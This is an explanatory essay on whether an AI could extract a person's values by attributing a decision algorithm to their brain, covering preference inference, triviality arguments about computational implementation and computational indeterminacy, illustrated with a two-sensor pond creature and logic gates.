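# Attributing a Decision Algorithm to a Brain in Order to Extract Its Values

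## What would it take to read a person's values off the algorithm in their brain?

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems pursue goals that people would endorse. It requires stating a person's values precisely enough for a machine to use. Some proposals define those values by assuming that the brain runs a decision algorithm, a formal procedure that holds beliefs of varying strength, scores outcomes as better or worse, and turns sensory input into choices. On this approach, a person's values are the ones the algorithm contains, or would contain after some correction. An AI with a detailed enough model of the brain would work out the algorithm, extract the values and act on them.

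The approach assumes there is a fact about which algorithm a given brain runs. Brains consist of cells with voltages and connections, none of which is labeled as a belief or a preference. Finding an algorithm in a brain therefore requires matching its physical states to the parts of a formal procedure. Mathematics defines computation abstractly, which leaves open what must be true of a physical object for it to carry out a particular computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the "problem of computational implementation." If two matchings fit the same brain equally well but attribute different values to it, an AI needs some reason to serve one set of values rather than the other.

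### Why not go by what people say or do

Asking people what they want is much simpler, but a request combines a value with a belief, and a helper who wants to correct the belief and keep the value has to be able to tell them apart. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at, gives an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but fails what Yudkowsky calls his volition, roughly what he would choose if he knew the facts. In a harsher example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, someone asks for orange juice without knowing that the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous.

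People also misreport their values, even to themselves. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, the explanation is a rationalisation, and Fred sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. Neither the decision nor the explanation would reveal this. Yudkowsky therefore allows that an AI might start from a complete readout of Fred's brain state, though he describes the step from readout to volition only as "something complicated".

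A second alternative is to infer people's values from their choices. Economists call this revealed preference, an approach that assumes people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, object that a person who fails to reach an achievable goal may not have wanted to fail. Human errors are also systematic. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. Some patterns of choice fit no ranking. For example, Arbital describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions.

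More observation would not solve this problem. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers an idealised case with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he considers the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what that human wants wide open. A perfect model of behaviour reproduces the person's mistakes too, so a system that is to do better than the person needs an account of which parts are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise the point by dividing a person into a reward function, which scores actions in situations, and a planner, which takes a reward function and produces behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so even a complete record of behaviour cannot by itself rule out any reward function.

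The inside of a brain offers evidence of intermediate steps that behaviour lacks. The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates the difference with two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. They behave alike but run different algorithms. Perhaps two people who behave alike could likewise differ in what they value. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, a specification written as program code, relies so heavily on inner structure that, according to Ku (2021), in *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, conscious desires count for little unless a person's own standards of reflection endorse them.

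Christiano doubts that examining the brain's algorithm would reveal a person's values so easily. Human decisions result from a messy set of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. Research in cognitive science might eventually show that the question of what a brain is really trying to achieve is not well defined. The most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hoped to extract.

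### A creature with two sensors

The ideas are easier to grasp in something much smaller than a brain, such as an imaginary pond animal with a sensor for sugar and a sensor for bitterness, each either on or off. Both sensors feed a taste cell, which feeds a drive cell, which controls a muscle that moves the animal towards or away from the water ahead. The animal's physical state at a given moment is the condition of all these parts, down to the voltages.

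A causal model describes how the parts depend on one another. It consists of variables and a rule for each variable that depends on others. For the creature, with Sugar and Bitter equal to 1 when their sensor is on and 0 when it is off, three rules are enough:

- Taste = Sugar − Bitter
- Drive = 6 × Taste − 2 (in millivolts)
- Movement = approach if Drive is above 0, otherwise withdraw

Such rules also determine what would happen under an intervention, which sets one variable from outside, overriding that variable's own rule and leaving the others in place. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it sets the flame, regardless of the knob and the igniter. In the creature, an electrode could hold the drive cell at +4 millivolts. The animal would then approach even bitter water, but its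 taste cell would stay at the level set by the sensors, because the taste cell influences the drive cell and not the reverse.

The creature's policy, the rule that fixes what it does in each situation, is to approach water that is sweet and not bitter and to withdraw from everything else. The policy leaves out how the sensors lead to the movement. A finite-state automaton describes some of that process. It is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state and the output for every combination of state and input. The creature's automaton could have three states called High, Middle and Low. One row of its table would read: from High, with both sensors on, go to Middle and withdraw. The states have no inner parts and are defined only by their place in the table. Since this animal has no memory, the next state doesn't depend on the current one. An animal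 that stayed wary for a while after a bitter taste would need a table in which the next state did depend on the current one.

An implementation mapping is a function from the physical states of a system to the formal states of an algorithm, here from the voltages to High, Middle and Low. Chalmers requires that, for every row of the table, if the system is in a physical state that maps to the row's starting state and receives the matching input, this must cause it to move to a physical state that maps to the row's next state and to produce the matching output. The requirement covers even rows that never come up in the creature's life. Chalmers makes it this strict to block triviality arguments, according to which almost every physical object would run almost every algorithm.

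So far the creature has labels but no values. A decision algorithm adds credences, a utility function, and a rule for choosing. Credences are degrees of belief, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. The utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. The rule uses both to choose an action. In the standard case, it picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences in those outcomes.

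On a natural reading, the taste cell represents the creature's credence that there is good food ahead, which is 0.7 in sweet water, 0.4 when both sensors or neither is on, and 0.1 in bitter water. Reaching good food has utility +1, approaching water without it −1, and withdrawing 0. In sweet water the expected utility of approaching is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4, which is greater than 0, so the animal approaches. In the other two conditions it is −0.2 and −0.8, so the animal withdraws. On this reading, the drive cell, at +4, −2 and −8 millivolts in the three conditions, represents the expected utility of approaching at 10 millivolts per unit of utility.

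### What the brain does, which algorithm that is, and which part counts as values

A claim about somebody's values that rests on their brain answers three different questions, and it helps to keep them apart.

A causal model of a brain describes what the brain physically does, and experiments can test it. Nobody has a complete causal model of a human brain, so proposals tend to assume one. MetaEthical.AI assumes unlimited computation and a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it.

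To identify which algorithm that activity implements, we need an implementation mapping, which matches physical states to states of the algorithm. A complete causal model does not include one. Two scientists could agree about what every cell in the creature does and still disagree about whether the taste cell represents a credence.

Reading values off an algorithm requires deciding which part of it counts as values. If the natural reading is correct and bitterness in this pond is harmless, the animal turns away from good meals. A helper who counts only the utility function as its values will treat the low credence as a mistake and steer the animal to the food, while a helper who treats the whole policy as what the animal wants will leave it hungry. Human algorithms would raise harder cases, since one person may have both a craving and a principle that condemns it. Yudkowsky sides with Fred's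 wish to be rid of his hatred over the hatred itself, but someone with the same brain scan could make the opposite judgment about which part to keep.

### One creature, opposite values

Even an animal this simple can be read as running more than one algorithm. On the natural reading, it is a food-lover. A second reading reverses the utilities, so that reaching good food is worth −1 and approaching water without it is worth +1, and has the animal choose the action with the lowest expected utility. This animal, the blunderer, hates food, knows where it is, and always picks the worse option. A third reading keeps the reversed utilities but has the animal choose the action with the highest expected utility, and flips its credences, so that sweet water makes it confident that there is no food ahead. This deluded animal hates food and tries to avoid it, but is reliably wrong about where it is.

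| Reading | Utility of reaching good food | Credence in good food, sweet water | Expected utility of approaching sweet water | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-lover | +1 | 0.7 | +0.4 | take the highest |
| Blunderer | −1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | take the lowest |
| Deluded | −1 | 0.3 | +0.4 | take the highest |

All three readings predict that the animal will approach sweet water and withdraw from everything else. They also agree on what happens inside the animal, because each is a consistent relabelling of the same two cells. The blunderer reading takes +4 millivolts in the drive cell to mean −0.4, where the food-lover reading takes it to mean +0.4. The deluded reading relabels the taste cell instead. Setting the voltage of either cell with an electrode cannot show which reading is right, because all three predict the same movement at every voltage. A machine trying to help the animal would bring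 it food if it accepted the food-lover reading, and take food away if it accepted either of the others.

Choosing the simplest description does not show which reading of the creature is true, although scientists do favour the simpler of two theories that fit the data. The usual measure of simplicity is description complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A million zeros have a low description complexity, because a one-line program prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, because no program much shorter than the list will reproduce it. The measure depends somewhat on the programming language. The blunderer's description is the same as the food-lover's, except for an added instruction to reverse the utilities and the rule. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result for planners and reward functions, which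 is that a reward function and its exact opposite are about equally complex in any language that can express the reversal briefly. Their proof takes only behaviour as evidence, but knowing about the creature's cells does not help either, because the reversal extends to them.

A critic can rule out the blunderer by defining utility as whatever an agent's choices tend to maximise. An animal that "minimises" reversed utility is then just the food-lover, described oddly. This doesn't rule out the deluded animal, which does maximise its utility. Ruling that one out takes a further premise, for instance that beliefs are mostly true. Nor can utility be exactly what choices maximise, because then nobody could ever choose badly by their own standards, and Fred's request for box A would have to count as a wish for an empty box. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who judge each other's wants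 and errors, and often agree, must share what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone does not supply.

Attributing an algorithm to a human brain requires many more decisions than attributing one to this animal's brain. Researchers must choose a level of description, from molecules through neurons to the vocabulary of everyday psychology, and decide whether the irregular firing of neurons is part of the algorithm or noise to average away. They must draw a boundary around the deciding system. Chalmers, discussing people who can neither see nor hear, suggests counting stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as the input, which moves the boundary inward. Researchers must also decide whether to read the values from a person's current policy or from the learning that produced it and will go on to change it, and whether a brain contains one agent or several with different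 aims. They need an account of what the variables represent. As a commenter on Ku's talk pointed out, nobody can name the goal of a thermostat without knowing whether its switch runs to a heater or to an air conditioner. Finally, they must distinguish odd choices that reflect odd values from those that are simply errors.

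## Does every object run every algorithm?

These decisions are worth making only if a brain runs some algorithms and not others. If the triviality arguments are right, a stone contains Fred's hatred of Steve just as Fred's brain does, and Fred's brain also contains a lifelong affection for Steve. An AI that searched a brain for values would then find every possible set of values and couldn't learn which ones the person holds.

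The Australian philosopher Ian Hinckfuss raised an early version of the worry in a conference discussion in 1978. A pail of water in the sun looks still, but so much is happening among its molecules that the water might, for a while, go through the same pattern of changes as a human brain. If having a mind is just a matter of going through the right pattern, the pail would then have a mind until the pattern broke up. The philosopher William Lycan, who published the example in 1981, took it to be about chance.

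John Searle claimed in 1990 that an object can implement a program without any coincidence. He argued that, under the right interpretation, his wall implements Wordstar, a word-processing program of the period, because computational descriptions depend on an observer and are not part of the physics. He gave few details of the interpretation, but Hilary Putnam had already described how to construct one, using a rock as his example.

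### A rock between 12:00 and 12:07

Putnam's proof appeared in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, and its main part concerns finite-state automata that receive no input. The proof needs a test for when an object implements such an automaton. The loosest test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the simple mapping account, requires only some mapping from the object's states to the automaton's formal states under which, whenever the object is in a state that maps to one formal state, it goes on to a state that maps to the next one in the automaton's table. Chalmers sets out the proof as follows.

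1. The rock never returns to exactly the same total physical state, because it is always receiving radiation and gravitational influence from some natural clock.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the collection of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since no state repeats, no two collections overlap.
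3. Choose an automaton, for instance one that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. Define a new physical state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and b as "s2 or s4 or s6". Map a to A and b to B.

Under this mapping the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The recipe works for any other table without inputs. If the table had called for ABCCCCC, Putnam would have grouped s3 through s7 and mapped them to C.

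Chalmers does not pursue the obvious objection that nobody would regard "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" as a real property of a rock. That objection needs an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and he doubts that a suitable one exists. A preference for simple mappings is one attempt to draw that line. Chalmers also accepts that the rock never repeats a state.

Chalmers objects to the meaning of "if" in Putnam's construction, where "if the rock is in a, it goes to b" describes only what happened on one occasion. He requires a strong conditional, meaning that the rock would go from a to b however it came to be in a. Laws of nature hold in this way. A gravitational force that acted only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, would not count as a law.

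The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a simpler rock example to show how the conditional fails. As the morning sun warms a rock, its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock seems to run an automaton that alternates between 0 and 1. But the sun causes this sequence, not the rock's being at T, so a rock at T in the evening may well not warm to T+1.

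Putnam argued that the rock's state determines its next state, since a mathematically omniscient being could calculate it. But the calculation uses the influences that will reach the rock during the following minute. Chalmers replies that using this information is illegitimate, and hardly more interesting than noting that if we fix the rock's next state, its next state is fixed.

The proof also neglects the transitions that the rock never makes. Suppose the automaton has further states, with C leading to D and D to E. Putnam's rock never enters a state that maps to C, and his proof does not establish what it would do in such a state. As a statement about what happened, "whenever the rock was in C, it went to D" is true, but only because the rock was never in C. Putnam has therefore matched the rock only to a trace, the list of states an automaton goes through on one run.

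Most of what matters in a decision algorithm is not in the trace. Fred's utility function ranks outcomes he will never face, and a helper needs it for choices he has not made yet.

### A clock, a dial and a video camera

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument by adding a clock and a dial, which are both common in ordinary objects. A clock, in his sense, is any part of an object that reliably passes through a sequence of different states whatever its surroundings do. A dial is a part with many possible settings that keeps whichever setting it has. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial, and radioactive decay perhaps as a clock.

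Take an automaton in which A and B lead to each other, while C leads to D, D to E and E back to C. The mapping assigns a formal state to every combination of clock and dial:

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
| Dial 2 | C | D | E | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the object only ever goes through A and B, but every strong conditional still holds. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone from C to D to E, and any combination of clock and dial states that maps to D leads at the next tick to one that maps to E. The clock must never run out of new states, but Chalmers thinks that most continuous systems probably contain such a clock. Every object with such a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no input.

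He concludes that automata without input are the wrong tool for describing minds. Each state has exactly one successor, so the table is just a few unbranching paths that end in loops, and even a wind-up toy has that much structure. A person would have gone through different states if their circumstances had been different, and a description of a mind has to include those possibilities.

The clock no longer works once the automaton takes inputs, because it ticks the same way whatever the input. Chalmers replaces it with an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a tape that records them all. He maps each possible recording to the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs. The dial again supplies starting points for any states this mapping leaves out. If the object also gives the right outputs for all possible inputs,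 every strong conditional holds.

The result no longer applies to rocks, because they don't behave like people, but it is still awkward. Of the two machines described earlier that always output zero, one first tests for primes and the other is idle. Adding a tape and a dial to the idle machine makes it implement the prime tester's automaton. Chalmers accepts this consequence of the definition, though he finds it counterintuitive.

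He concludes that anyone with the right behaviour would run a given automaton as long as they carried a video camera and had a dial in their pocket. Suppose one woman gives to charity out of sympathy and another out of fear of gossip, and the two would act alike in every possible situation. With a camera and a dial, the sympathetic woman implements the fearful woman's automaton. The reason for looking inside brains was to find differences that behaviour conceals, but on this definition we would learn almost nothing from looking inside that we couldn't learn from behaviour.

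A standard theorem about automata leads to a similar conclusion without any camera. If two finite-state automata always give the same outputs for the same inputs, both also implement a common, simpler automaton with the same behaviour. The pond animal's movement depends only on its present sensors, so its simplest such automaton has a single state, which merges High, Middle and Low. If mental properties always belong to the simplest automaton that accounts for the behaviour, then creatures that behave alike have the same mind. Chalmers says that to avoid this conclusion, one must give up either that principle or the idea that finite-state automata are the right description of a mind. He proposes a different kind of automaton.

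### States with parts

A brain consists of billions of interacting parts, so Chalmers defines a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components. Each component has a finite number of possible values and a rule that gives its next value from the current values of all components and the inputs. To implement one, an object must divide into distinct physical regions, one for each component, and the strong conditionals must hold for every combination of component values.

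The pond animal is a small example if each cell takes one step to respond. Its two components, the taste cell and the drive cell, have three possible values each, which makes nine combinations. With four possible inputs, there are 36 conditionals to satisfy. Some of these involve combinations that normally arise only for a moment, such as the taste cell at −1 while the drive cell is still at +4. An experimenter could produce any of the nine combinations with two electrodes.

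The components must occupy separate regions, because otherwise any object that implements the nine-state automaton, in which each combination is a single unstructured state, would also count as having two components. One could define "the taste component is 1" as "the object is in any state that maps to a combination with taste 1", and define the drive component in the same way. The object, which could be a tape recorder, would then have a taste cell and a drive cell by definition, although nothing in it separates them.

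This condition makes a false implementation very hard to build. Suppose an automaton has three components, and a false implementation gives each corresponding physical region its own tape. If the tapes hold the recordings a, b and c, the input I changes them to aI, bI and cI. This fails because the true rule for the first component may depend on the values of the other two, and the first tape contains no information about them. If b were replaced with a different recording, the first tape would still become aI, even when the rule required a different result.

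Each region of the impostor must go from its own recording to the combined recording abcI, so that the mapping can later recover what the true rule would have given. This more than triples the length of each recording at every step, so after 100 steps it has grown by a factor of more than 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47. In general, if each of n components can carry k different values at one step, each must be able to carry k^n at the next and k^(n²) at the one after. The space needed to store one of k^m possibilities is proportional to m, so the size of the impostor multiplies by n at every step. With a billion components, nine steps would multiply it by 10^81, and there are only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could implement a complex automaton in this way.

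His answer to Searle's wall follows from the same requirement. Even if a sequence of the wall's states matched a sequence of Wordstar's, the wall almost certainly lacks the causal organisation to behave as Wordstar would have if it had been in other states.

He leaves two problems open. First, an astronomically large impostor remains logically possible, though he thinks it should not count. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or requiring each state to be causally relevant to what the system does, but he does not work out either condition. Second, the condition on regions may be too strict. Computers with virtual memory store a variable wherever there is free space and follow a pointer to it, so the variable has no region of its own. Brains might pose the same difficulty. If the same cells carried a person's credences and utilities in overlapping patterns, the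 brain would not count as having both components under the current condition.

### An empty scale that finds a prime number

The growth argument does little to rule out short computations, which end before the growth matters. The medical physicist Mallah shows this with a weighing scale in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*. Eight weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 grams each have their own spot on the scale. Every combination of weights gives a different total, so the position of the pointer reveals which weights are present.

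Now let each weight stand for one digit of an eight-digit binary number. For each weight, we can choose whether its presence means 1 or 0. Suppose absence means 1 for the 16-gram and 1-gram weights, and presence means 1 for the others. The empty scale then stands for 00010001, which is 17. Finally, map each pointer position to "prime" or "not prime" according to the number the weights represent. Zero grams maps to "prime". Adding the 2-gram weight makes the number 19, so 2 grams also maps to "prime". Adding the 4-gram weight instead makes it 21, so 4 grams maps to "not prime".

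This arrangement meets Chalmers's conditions. The weights occupy separate regions, and for any choice of weights, the pointer would have moved to a correctly labeled position. But the scale only adds weights, and whoever wrote the mapping had to find the 54 primes below 256 and include them.

Mallah's remedy is to limit how much the physical states may reveal. He proposes two rules for what he calls basic independence:

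- From the physical state that maps to a component's present value, together with the laws governing the system, it must not be possible to work out the earlier values that produced it, beyond what the present formal value already reveals.
- The physical variables that map to one component must not reveal the values of other components at the same time.

The scale breaks the rule about earlier values. The input can't be identified from the answer "prime" alone, but it can be read from a pointer at 2 grams. A genuine prime tester would discard that information on the way to its answer. The rules also exclude the clock and dial, because every present and past value in the table can be read from their combined state. Mallah prefers these rules to Chalmers's requirement of separate regions partly because he thinks location in space, like energy, is too specific to physics to belong in a definition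 of computation.

Mallah admits that the strict rules exclude too much. In the pond animal, the taste cell has the value 0 both when neither sensor is on and when both are. If its voltage were a hundredth of a millivolt higher in one of these cases, a careful observer could tell them apart, and the cell would break the rule even though the difference has no effect on the animal. Mallah therefore groups the voltages into non-overlapping ranges, treats each range as one value, and asks what an observer could learn from the range alone. Without an allowance of this kind, probably no brain would satisfy the rules.

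### Do the unused transitions matter?

Nearly all of these replies depend on what an object would have done in other circumstances, which Bishop (2002) regards as their weak point in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He starts from a machine that Alan Turing described, in which a wheel clicks through three positions unless a lever brakes it, and a lamp lights at one of them. The machine's state table branches because the wheel's next position depends on the lever. If the lever's settings are fixed in advance for a given number of clicks, only a single sequence of states remains, and Putnam's method can match that sequence to the states of a rock.

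Bishop then imagines a robot that looks at a red square throughout, and supposes that running its program gives it an experience of red. Someone removes the transitions the program never uses, one at a time, until only clockwork remains. No removal changes what happens in the robot, so it seems absurd that any one of them would make the experience fade. But if the clockwork robot experiences red, so does the rock. Bishop concludes that running a program cannot produce experience.

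Mallah answers with a different series of removals, in which someone takes away pieces of a brain one by one and, by extreme luck, the remaining pieces keep receiving exactly the inputs that the missing ones would have sent. In the end hardly any brain is left, so the experience must have diminished, although the person could not have noticed a change at any stage. If so, the clockwork robot's unchanged reports are poor evidence that its experience has stayed the same. The dispute is still open. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes it among fourteen challenges to digital consciousness, because computation depends on what could have happened, while experience presumably depends only on what does happen.

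The objection has much less force against reading values from a brain, because a preference concerns more than one occasion. A clockwork copy of someone who refused a bribe this morning would make the same movements if the bribe were larger or if nobody had offered one. The copy therefore can't be used to find out what the person would do for more money, and an AI trying to act on someone's values needs to know things like that. One could accept everything Bishop says about the red square and still insist on strong conditionals for attributing values.

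Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that the combinatorial-state automaton does not represent algorithms clearly and can perform any computation in a single step, since nothing limits how complicated the rule for one component may be. Without further restrictions, it can even "compute" functions that no computer can. Brown also suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without input have trivial implementations much like those the formalism was meant to exclude. According to Mallah, Chalmers again acknowledged in a reply to critics the same year that his conditions admit some false implementations.

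The complaint about single steps matters more for extracting values than for Chalmers's original purpose. An automaton with a single rule from sensory input to movement could reproduce a person's whole policy without having any component that is a credence or a utility. Strong conditionals can therefore show that a brain implements such an automaton without showing that the brain contains anything to extract.

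### Functions, information and usefulness

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and others have developed a mechanistic account of computation, which adds a condition about what an object's parts are for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computer on this account is a mechanism whose organised parts have the function of processing states according to rules that could apply equally well to other materials. A rock's parts have no such function, so on this account a rock does not compute, however its states are mapped to those of an algorithm. The account also allows for mistakes. Under a purely causal account, a faulty computer that gives the wrong answer has correctly computed something else, whereas under the mechanistic account it has failed at its own task.

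To make that distinction about people, an AI looking for their values would first need to know where a brain's functions come from. If they come from natural selection, the function of the pond animal's drive cell is whatever the cell did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce. This raises Christiano's worry again about what a principled answer would be.

Neal Anderson and Piccinini argue in a 2024 book that the mapping itself must meet an additional condition, which they call physical-computational equivalence. In *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, they state it as a requirement that physical states carry neither more nor less information about the evolving computation than the formal states they map to. The warming rock violates this condition because its temperature reveals whether the current state is the first or second 1 in the sequence, and the formal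 state 1 does not. The condition resembles Mallah's rule about earlier values, but it applies to the whole course of the computation.

Kersten's (2026) review of Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation* describes how the book deals with a construction modelled on Chalmers's. The construction's mapping has the right states and transitions but fails on information, so Anderson and Piccinini class it as a weak description. They call a mapping "robust" only if it also passes the test of equivalence, and they require a robust mapping for genuine implementation. They conclude that not every object computes and that cognition does involve robust computation, though finding it in the brain will take empirical work.

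One critic of the book doubts that any such test is necessary. *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?* compares computing with counting. The number of things on a table depends on what one is counting, and people choose the concept that suits their purpose. Scientists could likewise use whichever computational description suits their purpose, without a general rule for which ones are legitimate. That seems reasonable for neuroscience, but it is a poor basis for extracting values, because the values an AI finds in Fred's brain would then depend partly on the purposes of whoever built the AI.

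Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, try to show how much of a system's description doesn't depend on who is describing it. Their subject is consciousness, but their distinctions apply to any claim about what a system computes. Names for states, such as calling a voltage "1" or "red", are arbitrary. The choice of boundary, variables and possible interventions depends on theory, but it can be wrong, because it leads to predictions about what interventions will do. Once those choices are fixed, the system's responses to intervention determine the right level of detail, given a criterion such as how well its states predict what happens next.

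Their example is a small network that stores patterns and settles into the nearest one. If one unit is disturbed slightly, the others pull it back, but a large enough disturbance moves the network to another pattern. A lookup table with the same inputs and outputs lacks these internal dynamics, and changing its stored entries reveals the difference.

Ma and Kanai count a property as belonging to the system itself only if it survives any renaming of states that leaves the dynamics unchanged. The triviality arguments fail this test, but so does the difference between the food-lover and the blunderer, which are two labellings of the same cells. By this standard, nothing inside the pond animal makes it true that it likes food. Ma and Kanai leave open whether relations to the environment also help determine what a system computes, and an advocate of value extraction would probably have to look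 to those relations for a fact that makes it true.

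## Can a brain that passes the causal tests still run several algorithms?

Chalmers's conditions exclude the stone, but they allow one object to run more than one algorithm, as Chalmers accepts. Every system implements a trivial automaton with one state, and he expects a brain to implement many automata, depending on which part of it we consider and in how much detail. Much of this is harmless, since a true description of whole brain regions is compatible with a true description of single cells. It becomes a problem for extracting values when two algorithms fit the same parts at the same moment but imply different values for the person. Philosophers use the term computational indeterminacy for any case in which one physical system satisfies the conditions for running two or more different algorithms at once.

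### A gate that computes AND or OR

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) begins with an electronic gate that has two inputs and one output. Every voltage in it is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. If high stands for true, the gate computes AND, because its output is true only when both inputs are true. If low stands for true, it computes OR, because its output is true whenever at least one input is. The strong conditionals hold under either convention.

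This ambiguity is very common. A few functions, such as NOT, keep the same truth table when you swap true and false, but Fresco and colleagues point out that these become rarer as the number of inputs grows. They make up 4 of the 16 functions with two inputs but only one in 65,536 of the functions with five, and neurons can have thousands of inputs.

However, exchanging the labels does not by itself change the values we read from a brain. Suppose the gate is in the brain of a woman called Mara, who is considering a plan. A high voltage on one input means "good for me", a high voltage on the other means "good for my neighbour", and a high output makes her go along with the plan. Described as AND, the gate makes her go along if the plan is good for both of them. If we exchange true and false on all three wires, the variables become "not good for me", "not good for my neighbour" and "refuse",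 and the gate computes OR. Under this description, Mara refuses if the plan is not good for her or not good for her neighbour. By De Morgan's law, denying "A and B" is the same as asserting "not A or not B", so the two descriptions give Mara the same policy and the same concern for her neighbour.

Her values would change only if the meanings also changed, so that a high voltage on the first input meant the plan was bad for her, as in the deluded reading of the pond animal.

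### Three levels, two moralities

Fresco and colleagues also discuss a gate, adapted from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, with three voltage ranges: low (1 to 3 volts), medium (3 to 5) and high (6 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case. To describe this gate with only two values, we have to group medium either with low, which gives AND, or with high, which gives OR.

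Suppose Mara has this gate instead, and each input shows how good the plan is for one of the two people. On a strict reading, only a high input means "good" and only a high output means approval. On a lenient reading, medium inputs and outputs count as well.

| Good for me | Good for you | Output | Strict reading (AND) | Lenient reading (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | good for neither: reject | good for neither: reject |
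| low | medium | medium | good for neither: reject | good for you: approve |
| low | high | medium | good for you: reject | good for you: approve |
| medium | low | medium | good for neither: reject | good for me: approve |
| medium | medium | medium | good for neither: reject | good for both: approve |
| medium | high | medium | good for you: reject | good for both: approve |
| high | low | medium | good for me: reject | good for me: approve |
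| high | medium | medium | good for me: reject | good for both: approve |
| high | high | high | good for both: approve | good for both: approve |

The two readings give opposite answers about whether Mara approves for seven of the nine kinds of plan. When one input is high and the other low, the readings are the same on who benefits but differ on whether Mara approves, because the strict reading requires a plan to benefit both people and the lenient reading requires it to benefit only one. If a plan was excellent for Mara and useless to her neighbour, an AI acting for her would drop it under the strict reading and carry it out under the lenient one.

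Both groupings pass Chalmers's tests, because the output always falls in the correct group whatever voltages the inputs have within their groups. Neither grouping resembles Putnam's "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", since each group is an unbroken range of a single physical quantity.

*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir) separates the two problems. Functional indeterminacy concerns how to group physical states into abstract ones, as with Mara's medium voltages. Interpretative indeterminacy concerns what the abstract states mean once the grouping is fixed, as with the exchange of true and false. Another of the paper's three-level gates computes OR under one grouping and XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, under another. Exchanging true and false cannot turn OR into XOR. Grouping is the more awkward problem for someone extracting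 values, because it can change the verdict even when everyone agrees on what the wires represent.

### Following the signal to the muscles

The natural way to choose a reading is to look at what the output does. If it goes to muscles that contract only above 6 volts, a medium output leaves Mara still, and the strict reading fits. If the muscles contract above 3 volts, the lenient reading fits. The reading of the output also determines the reading of the inputs, because a mixed reading fails the causal conditions. If medium counted as "good" on the inputs but not as approval on the output, two good inputs would produce approval when both were high but rejection when both were medium.

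Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, points out that this doesn't work if the movement also has levels. Suppose that low output produces no movement, medium output a weak movement and high output a strong one. Mara then refuses some plans, cooperates half-heartedly with others and fully with the rest. It is unclear whether half-hearted cooperation counts as approval, just as it was unclear whether medium voltage did. We could look instead at whether the plan goes ahead, but some plans can go ahead in part.

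Another option is to keep all three levels and say that Mara has three degrees of approval. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Coelho Mollo and Dewhurst hold a general view of this kind, on which a gate's computational structure is always its most basic one. Anderson and Piccinini's information condition also seems to favour keeping all three levels. On the strict reading, we can infer from a low output that both inputs were low, but from the formal value "reject" only that they were not both high. Shagrir objects to tying minds to the most detailed automaton, because a person would then lose her mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two.

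For a single gate, keeping three levels is probably the best answer, but it doesn't give Mara a utility function. The levels rank the plans but don't fix how far apart their utilities are. If a rejected plan has utility 0 and a fully approved one has utility 1, medium is 0 on the strict reading and 1 on the lenient one, but any number in between would also fit the order. A helper choosing between a guaranteed medium plan and an even chance of a high or a low one needs to know whether medium's utility is above one half. Other parts of Mara's brain, such as those that handle gambles, might supply that number.

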